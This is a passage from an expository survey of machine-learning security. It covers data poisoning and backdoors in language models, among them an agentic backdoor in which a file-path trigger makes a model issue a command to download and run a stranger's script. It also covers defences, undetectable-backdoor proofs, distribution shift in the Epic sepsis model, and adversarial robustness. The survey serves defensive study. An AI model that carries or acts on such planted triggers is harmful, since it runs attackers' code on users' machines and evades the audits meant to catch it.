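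A simple count suggests why the share of poisoned documents might matter so little here. If a model only tabulates what follows each phrase, and m poisoned documents contain the trigger while no clean document does, the attacker's continuation follows the trigger in m cases out of m, however large the corpus is. If he instead wants the model to prefer one car maker in every conversation, he has to outweigh n clean documents about cars, and his share of the evidence is m/(m + n), which shrinks as n grows. Real models are not tables, and they evidently need some minimum number of examples to learn a pattern, but on this reasoning the number of poisoned documents should matter for rare triggers and their share for behaviour that is always on.

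Results for always-on behaviour fit this fairly well. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted subliminal learning, the effect seen earlier with lists of numbers, to ordinary requests. The researchers told a teacher model to love a target such as the United Kingdom and to write concise answers, then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. In a test with Catholicism as the target, 2,000 poisoned answers mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Both mixtures were 40% poisoned, a share few attackers could achieve, and most of the experiments used entirely poisoned data.

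The share of poisoned data also matters when the attacker wants to damage the whole model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) pre-trained language models with a fraction ε of the tokens corrupted and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of matching clean models. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C·ε^a, where both C and a changed with model size and training time. They prove that a would normally be 2 if the training objective varied smoothly with ε. In that case, poison moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and a small move away from the minimum of a smooth loss raises the loss in proportion to the square of the distance, or ε².

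The exponents they measured were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues offer a possible explanation, a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. In one version of the model, the exponent is q/(q + 2), where a larger q means that extreme values are rarer. When q = 2, the exponent is one half, so an attacker who supplies a hundredth as much poison still does a tenth as much damage. The smooth theory would predict a ten-thousandth as much.

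False medical claims probably lie between these cases, because clean text contradicts them, but perhaps not often. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens with misinformation about vaccines. This took 2,000 generated articles, which cost about $5, and made the model's output 4.8% more likely to be harmful. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. Alber and colleagues calculated that the same attack on Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That figure assumes that the poisoned share of the corpus must stay the same. If the number of poisoned articles matters more than their share, fewer would be enough.

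Documents also vary in length. Graf and colleagues set the attacker's goal at 250 comments and estimated that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get that many into a corpus. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. 250 comments would therefore contain only about 3% as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents, and it's doubtful that they would have the same effect.

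### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a far more dangerous behaviour, in which text from the public web makes an agent run a stranger's program on its user's computer. They used Alibaba's Qwen3 design to pre-train models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then post-trained each model on clean data to make it an agent that operates a computer through typed commands.

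In the strongest attack, the trigger was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. Such a path could occur naturally in requests on the company's machines, so the attacker would not have to put it there. When it appeared, the model was supposed to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a routine repair, and stated the rule linking the path to the command. Imitation transcripts of an assistant obeying the trigger were easier to spot and much less effective, with a success rate of 3.2% in the largest model, compared with 92.7% for the prose documents.

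To get these percentages, Hu and colleagues gave each model about 1,000 new requests, let it answer each one 32 times, and counted a request as a success for the attacker if at least one answer contained the command. They also published the success rate for a single answer, p. The last column of the table below is calculated from p using the formula 1 − (1 − p)³², which would hold if every request were equally vulnerable and the answers were independent.

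| Model size | At least one hit in 32 tries | Single try | Expected in 32 tries if all requests were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 20% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 98% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | Nearly 100% |

The measured rates are lower than the calculated ones because some requests set off the backdoor repeatedly while others never do. Results also varied widely between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the rate in 32 tries ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three seeds. An attacker whose trigger comes up thousands of times a day may need only one hit, so the 32-try rate is a fair measure of the attacker's prospects. The single-try rate is a better measure of the risk in any one task. Hu and colleagues searched the answers for the command and did not count actual break-ins. An agent without permission to run downloaded scripts could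 not have carried out the command.

With a rarer trigger, a row of ten unusual punctuation marks that the attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads, the largest model reached only 10.5% in 32 tries. After post-training, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of answers without a trigger. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests and the clean one 58.3%, so test scores would not have revealed the backdoor.

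Hu and colleagues also tested smaller shares of poisoned data. Their lowest rate in the 100-billion-token corpus, 0.0005%, came to 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, about as much text as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. With the punctuation trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single tries. The poison therefore still had a small effect after all the clean training, even at a share 200 times smaller than the original. But this was a single run, and 20 times as much poison produced the command for fewer requests, 0.8%, so chance clearly had a large influence.

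The corpus stayed the same size throughout, so the count and the share of poisoned documents fell together, and the result does not show that the count matters more. Hu and colleagues also ran some smaller models on smaller corpora. In all five of their tests with 250 documents, the command never appeared after post-training. With 50,000 documents and the punctuation trigger, it appeared for 0.6% of requests in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. If only the count mattered, those three figures should be similar. If only the share mattered, the smallest model should have been the most affected, because its corpus was the smallest. Each figure comes from one run, and model size changed along with the corpus, so the experiment cannot settle which matters more. It does suggest that 250 documents is the number needed for one simple behaviour, and that a dangerous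 one may need far more.

### Whether clean post-training removes a backdoor

Post-training, in which developers train a model further on data they have carefully chosen, did not remove Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor. It usually begins with fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Hu and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for commands that accomplish a task. The largest model's rate in 32 tries was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

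Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, saw the opposite. They planted a backdoor during fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests when a certain sentence followed the request. The attack needed 90 poisoned examples, 2% of the 4,500 that teach refusal, to succeed more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training with either of two common methods, DPO and PPO, then brought the success rate close to zero.

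The backdoor probably lay dormant after training on the clean examples. In larger models trained with PPO, poisoned fine-tuning data and poisoned preference data each failed alone but together produced a strong attack. If the clean examples had erased the original poison, the later poison should have failed as it did alone. The DPO results are weaker evidence for this, because poisoned preference data was nearly as effective alone. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs gave 92.8% success, while poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the pairs gave 100%. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that a developer who tests each stage separately will underestimate the danger.

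Both groups used preference data from the same public collection of conversations about harmful requests. For Sanderson and colleagues, that data rewarded refusal in the same situations where the backdoor was meant to produce compliance, so training directly counteracted it. For Hu and colleagues, the data had nothing to do with file paths or downloaded scripts, so it did not train the model to unlearn the command. This seems the most likely explanation for the different outcomes. However, the experiments also differed in when the poison was added and how much was used, roughly 100 million tokens against a few dozen examples. Each group varied the amount within its own set-up, but neither planted the same backdoor in both pre-training and fine-tuning, or tried the other's kind of behaviour, so the explanation remains untested.

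Model size doesn't have a consistent effect either. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues taught models to favour one brand over another, with no trigger, and found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the bias from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. All of these models are small by current standards, so either trend may not hold for the systems that companies now sell.

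### Attempts outside the laboratory

Artists have openly tried to poison image generators. In January 2024, Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool meant to deter companies from training on pictures without permission. It changes pictures slightly, so that a model trained on such pictures learns to associate, for example, the word "dog" with features of cats. In the laboratory, fewer than 100 altered pictures could spoil a model's output for one chosen word. The team reported 250,000 downloads in the first five days, which is good evidence of attempts but does not show that the altered pictures harmed any commercial model. No developer is known to have confirmed such harm.

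The Pravda network is harder to interpret. It consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people seem to read the sites, and the group suggested that they were meant for the software that collects text for language models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, then tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

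That result does not establish poisoning, because several of the chatbots searched the web and cited Pravda pages directly, so the claims could have come entirely from the search results. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found such claims in only about 5% of answers, mainly on topics where reliable sources had published little. The volume of material makes an attempt at poisoning plausible, but there is still no public proof that it changed a model through training.

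### Provenance, hashes and filters

A simple remedy for lapsed domains is for the people who compile a list of pictures to record a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes, so later users can reject any picture that doesn't match. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined added hashes after the researchers warned them, though several large collections that came out later in 2023 had none. For snapshots of Wikipedia, the researchers proposed taking pages in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them.

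A hash check rejects any file that has changed, and web content constantly changes for harmless reasons. By April 2022, 175 million pictures in LAION-400M no longer closely resembled the originals. Carlini and colleagues looked at a sample of the domains that hosted them and found nothing malicious. A developer who required matching hashes would have lost over 40% of the collection. A hash check also can't detect malicious content that was already on the page when someone recorded the hash, such as an attacker's comment.

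Fuller provenance helps more when an organisation knows its sources. The manufacturing company could train its assistant only on invoices that a clerk has paid and the supplier has acknowledged, which would keep out most of a fraudster's messages. No one can confirm every page of a web-scale corpus in this way. Graf and colleagues suggest partial measures, such as removing comments before extracting the text, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and flagging passages added since the previous crawl.

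Filtering by content has a mixed record. The quality filters that Graf and colleagues tested let through 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with natural ones, so they hardly distinguished the two. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed nonsense triggers, but about two-thirds of the planted false beliefs survived with their meaning intact.

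An imperfect filter can still be useful. If it catches a share f of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the corpus must have 250/(1 − f) reach the filter, which is 25,000 at f = 99%. But this calculation assumes that the attacker submits documents without knowing which will pass. If the filter is public, the attacker can test documents on it first and submit only those that pass.

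To give a defender the most favourable conditions, Draganov and colleagues told GPT-5.1-mini exactly how their attack worked and which target it promoted, and had it remove suspicious examples. They also had it paraphrase every answer in the dataset. None of the 11 defences they tested reliably stopped the attack, although the main ones did stop more conventional poisoning. The heavy dose of poisoned data made this a severe test, but the result still shows that some poisoned data has no suspicious passage for a filter to find.

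### Searching the finished model

Developers can also look for a backdoor after training. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is an early method for image classifiers. For each label, a program searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to almost any picture. Most labels require a large patch, so a patch of only a few pixels may be a planted trigger. The method assumes that the trigger is small and works on most pictures, and an attacker who knows this can choose a different kind.

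The search is much harder in a language model. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁵¹ ten-token sequences, so trying them at random is hopeless, and the tester may not know what misbehaviour to look for. Draganov and colleagues questioned their poisoned models directly, had another model interview them, and gave them the opening words of a confession to complete. These audits sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but they worked less well when the preference appeared only after a password.

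### Training that tolerates some poison

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, took a different approach that needs no detection. Their method limits how much any one example can influence the answer:

1. Compute a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with a procedure whose result depends only on the data in that part.
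3. Give every model one vote on each new input, and output the answer with the most votes.

Suppose the manufacturing company trains 50 models in this way to judge whether an invoice is genuine, and they vote 35 to 15 that it is. Each example that an attacker adds or removes belongs to only one part of the training data, so it can change only one model's vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, and the lead shrinks by two. Nine such changes can narrow the vote to 26 to 24 at most, which leaves the result unchanged, but a tenth could produce a tie. In general, r additions or removals cannot change the result if the lead is greater than 2r.

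The guarantee holds for any poison, including kinds nobody has thought of. Altering an existing example counts as both a removal and an addition, because the example's new hash may put it in another part. The 35 votes therefore protect against nine added examples but only four altered ones. The vote may still be wrong, since the guarantee is only that a few poisoned examples could not have changed it.

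Accuracy falls because each model learns from a fiftieth of the data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that at least half of the test answers would not change even if an attacker added more than 500 images to the training data. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the same guarantee held for up to nine added images.

The method is impractical for large language models. Even a unanimous vote would need at least 501 models to withstand 250 added documents. Dividing a corpus of 260 billion tokens among them would leave each with about 519 million, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model of 26 million parameters, and models that small write poor text. It's also unclear how they would vote on an essay, since no two would write the same one. The method is more practical for yes-or-no decisions with a modest amount of data, like the check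 on the invoice.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In their setting, a client pays a dishonest outside company to train a model. The attacker therefore controls the training itself and has much more power than a stranger who posts documents on the web.

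Their most general construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The attacker gives an honest model an extra component, which reads part of every input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the component outputs whatever the attacker wants. Otherwise, the system returns the honest model's output. The attacker can use the secret key to add a valid signature to any input with only tiny changes.

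Suppose an auditor can query both the honest model and the altered one, and finds an input on which they differ. That input must contain a valid signature, so the auditor has forged one without the key. If forgery is infeasible, as cryptography standardly assumes, then finding such an input is infeasible too. The proof covers only auditors who have limited computing power and can query the model but not inspect it. Someone who inspected it would see the component that checks signatures.

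Another theorem covers auditors who can see all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a narrow class of models called random Fourier feature networks, in which training begins by drawing random numbers and leaves them fixed. The attacker draws those numbers from a secretly structured distribution. Telling them apart from honestly drawn ones would require solving a version of "learning with errors" that cryptographers believe to be hard. The theorem doesn't cover language models trained in the usual way. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to general neural networks, assuming that the supplier delivers the model obfuscated, meaning cryptographically scrambled so that its parameters reveal nothing about how it works.

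Later work found ways around the theorems without contradicting them. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano et al., 2024) analyses a defender who must decide at run time whether each input contains the trigger. It proves that the defender can do this efficiently if the model belongs to a class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples and the attacker cannot choose the trigger freely.

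In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a way to neutralise a backdoor without looking for it. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function f of the input, and the model is right on nearly all random inputs. For an input x that may contain a trigger, the defender draws a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Since f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x), the result is very probably correct, and the model never receives x itself. They also prove that the method works for polynomials and a few other classes of function. Nobody knows of a similar identity for tasks such as judging whether an invoice is genuine.

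## Unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

A model trained on clean data can still fail in use, because circumstances have changed since the developers collected the data or because someone has altered an input to cause an error. A hospital that buys new scanners can measure the model's error rate on their scans and expect a similar rate next month. It can't predict the error rate under attack this way, because an attacker can resend any input that works.

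### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Statisticians distinguish several kinds of shift according to which probabilities change for an input x and its correct answer y.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs P(x) changes, but the relation P(y|x) between an input and its correct answer stays the same, as when the hospital bought more portable scanners.

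In *label shift*, the frequency of the answers, P(y), changes, but cases with the same answer look the same as before, so P(x|y) is constant. Suppose 10% of a hospital's scans showed a disease when it trained its model, and a vaccine has since reduced this to 1%. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a given scan shows the disease fall by a factor of (1/9)/(1/99) = 11, so a scan that had a 50% probability of showing it now has a probability of one in 12, or about 8%. Without an adjustment, the model will raise too many false alarms.

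In *concept shift*, P(y|x) itself changes. For example, after a supplier replaces its bank account, an invoice with the old account number is wrong, even though an identical invoice was correct the month before.

An operator can often detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, for instance by counting the portable scans. Concept shift may leave the inputs unchanged, in which case the operator can detect it only by obtaining correct answers for recent cases.

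### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

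They measured the area under the curve (AUROC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute reported that the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of hospitalisations. Only 12% of the alerts were right. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had used data from 405,000 patient encounters, so a small dataset is unlikely to explain the poor results.

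Part of the gap came from a disagreement about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Epic and the hospital could therefore label the same patient record differently. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. An order for antibiotics often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on it may give little early warning.

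Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the first version in which AUROCs ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it prospectively on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. At every site it outperformed the first version, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The table gives the new version's results, with the alert threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

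| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, even though both had adapted the model to their own patients. The model did better where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, which is easier to predict than sepsis that begins during a hospital stay. It also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour. The researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour but had no blood count, who made up 30% of the septic patients at Michigan.

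False alarms remain a heavy burden on staff, who would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeated alerts reduces the work but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. As of August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the first version and that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

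The model's measured performance also still depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, without showing doctors the results. The same predictions had an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three common definitions. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactic acid test, a common early step when sepsis is suspected. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports a similar gap between Epic's figures and independent ones for several of the company's other prediction tools, and recommends that hospitals test such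 tools locally.

### Monitoring a model in use

A test before deployment covers only the patients of that period, so Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUROC every week for about 24 weeks. They found no decline. They had around 240 sepsis cases a week. A small hospital with five a week would need most of a year to collect 240, and a sudden change could do a lot of harm in that time.

A model in use can also influence the data that people judge it by. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted patients as septic only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, among other criteria. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient is more likely to be counted as septic and the alert as correct. The sepsis rate did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small, though these hospitals were already getting alerts from the old version. Running a model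 silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, avoids the problem until the hospital turns on the alerts.

Many businesses don't learn whether a prediction was correct unless someone checks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) recommend in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that every operator have people carefully check a random sample of predictions. If n random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The invoice assistant had to make fewer than one wrong payment in about 1,330, so a clerk would need to check some 4,000 randomly chosen payments without finding a mistake. The result would apply only to the period sampled, and the sample could easily miss a single large fraud.

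### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify individual unfamiliar inputs, so that the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. The model's own confidence is the easiest signal, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose a model trained on measurements between −2 and 2 estimates the probability of a disease as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the measurement. For a measurement of 10, far outside the training range, it gives a probability of 99.995%.

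Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training examples, often using the model's internal representations. To test one, developers might set the cutoff so that 95% of familiar test inputs pass, then count how many inputs from another dataset also pass. But the unfamiliar inputs that turn up later may be quite different from the dataset the developers chose.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues studied under what conditions any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. They extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if an algorithm exists whose error approaches the best achievable error as the training set grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

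Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs from training data alone has been proved impossible in general, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. In the extreme case, the two look exactly alike. If a share α of the inputs in use is unfamiliar, accepting every input then gives an error rate of α, and rejecting every input gives 1 − α. The better choice depends on α, which no amount of training data reveals.

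Detection is not always learnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. For a standard class of neural networks, Fang and colleagues showed that detection across all non-overlapping cases is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection works, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. They concluded that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

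In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper. They showed that detection can be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, even with no limit on the number of examples the algorithm can use. After any finite number of examples, unfamiliar inputs could still lie in the gaps between those examples.

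Detection becomes learnable if all unfamiliar inputs lie more than some known distance τ from all familiar ones. A detector can then accept an input only if it is within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the examples cover more of the space. Covering every possible input takes billions of examples if inputs consist of ten measurements, each ranging over ten times τ. Real data usually occupy a much smaller region, which is probably one reason detectors work better in practice than the general theorems suggest.

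Under the distance condition, a detector would help the invoice assistant catch a holiday photograph in the inbox, which is far from any invoice. It would let through a fraudster's copy of a real invoice with one account number changed, because the copy is very close to the original.

### Small changes with large effects

Researchers define adversarial examples, the altered inputs behind evasion attacks, by the size of the alteration. Let f be the model, x an input with correct answer y, and A(x) the attacker's version of x. In the usual formal definition, as Raff and colleagues give it, the attack succeeds if

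‖A(x) − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(A(x)) ≠ y.

Here ε is the largest change allowed, as measured by the norm ‖·‖ₚ. With p = ∞, the norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The definition assumes that a change this small does not alter the correct answer. Unlike a backdoor trigger, an adversarial example does not require tampering with the model's training.

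*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) gave a simple reason why small changes can matter so much. Suppose a model multiplies each of d pixel values by a weight of size w, positive or negative, and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can lower the total by εwd by changing each value by ε in the right direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the total by only εw√d. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the deliberate change has about 388 times the effect of the random one.

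Although a neural network is not a simple sum, an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. The attacker changes the image slightly in that direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

### Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

In adversarial training, developers train the model on such attacks. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

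min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the attacker's change, and E for the average over the training distribution. The loss L measures how wrong the output is. The inner part finds the most harmful change to each example, and the outer part finds the parameters that make these worst cases least harmful on average.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it. For each batch of examples, it takes perhaps ten gradient steps that increase the loss, trims any change larger than ε, and then adjusts the parameters using the altered examples. With ten attack steps, training takes about 11 times as much computation. Raff and colleagues put the increase at 100 to more than 1,000 times, which the attack steps alone would not explain.

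Adversarial training also tends to make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Madry and colleagues' network scored 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of images correctly when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

An artificial example, adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), shows why accuracy and robustness can conflict. The correct answer y is +1 or −1, and one feature of the input equals y 95% of the time. Another 1,000 features each have a mean of 0.1y and independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each is almost useless alone, but the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.032, so the sign of that average is right 99.9% of the time.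 An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 can move their average from about 0.1y to about −0.1y, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift cannot change the sign of the first feature. A robust model should therefore rely on that feature alone, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

Larger models and more training data have reduced the loss of accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% on unaltered pictures. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% with further scaling, and estimated a similar limit for people, since some altered pictures no longer clearly show the original object. *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to 75.3%, and reported 62.1% on the larger photographs of ImageNet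 for changes of up to 4 levels.

For models that combine images with text, *Double Visual Defense* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) used adversarial training from the beginning, whereas earlier work had mostly fine-tuned a finished model. It reported that robustness improved on the previous best by about 20% on ImageNet and about 30% in image captioning. These figures cover small changes to pixels, but not prompt injection, in which an attacker can write legible instructions in the picture.

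Such scores are also only as reliable as the attacks used to measure them. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) notes that adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target, have repeatedly defeated defences with high published scores.

### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) offers a guarantee that holds against every attack within a certain distance, including ones not yet invented. The system classifies an input by making many copies of it, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, running the model on all of them and returning the most common answer.

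Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer under this noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The system's answer cannot change if the attacker's alteration has a length, in the p = 2 norm, of less than

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

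The proof uses the worst possible model with those probabilities. For an alteration in a given direction, the worst model has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. In that model, an alteration of length r lowers the probability of the leading answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). In the example, both reach 50% when r is 0.64. Any other model with the same starting probabilities keeps its leading answer under any alteration shorter than that.

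The distance is small in practical terms. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.64 spread evenly over a photograph with 150,528 values alters each by less than half of one brightness level. More noise can increase the distance but also makes pictures harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test pictures against changes of length up to 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification.

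The certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same, but the answer may be wrong. The certificate also has a small chance of being invalid, because the system estimates the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies. Producing each certified answer takes a lot of computation, since the model has to run on thousands of copies. The certificate does not cover changes that are large in pixel terms, such as a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign.

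Evtimov and colleagues consider this last limit the most serious in practice. They examined deployed machine learning systems with millions of users and concluded that most relevant attackers either cannot make tiny changes to pixels or do not need to limit themselves to such changes. For example, other researchers made a self-driving car stop or leave its lane by projecting false signs and lane markings onto the road. Many of the weaknesses that Evtimov and colleagues found were in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models, so a more robust model would not have fixed them.

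### The case for managing without robust models

Raff and colleagues go further and argue that most organisations can manage the risk of adversarial attacks without robust models. Their premise is that robustness is worthwhile only if it prevents more loss than it causes. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors are equally harmful, the two models perform equally well when z = A·p. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to make no more errors overall.

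Their next premise is that robust models usually lose more accuracy than this and cost more to train. If the extra training costs D per prediction, the robust model pays for itself only when each error costs more than D/(A·p − z). If z exceeds A·p, it never pays for itself.

They also hold that attacks are rare for most organisations. An attacker with full knowledge of a model has usually broken into the company already, and could do more damage by simpler means. Someone who wants to falsify a diagnosis, for instance, can edit the medical record instead of the scan. Attackers with partial knowledge succeed much less often than laboratory results suggest. In one realistic test their success rate was 33% or less, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

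The final premise is that ordinary controls can reduce the risk more cheaply. An organisation can require users to register, add hand-written checks, retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and audit random predictions. Raff and colleagues support this with eight cases, mostly from a public list of attacks on machine learning. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million with false invoices. In-person registration and a cryptographic key for each user would have prevented much of this, whereas a more robust face model might not have.

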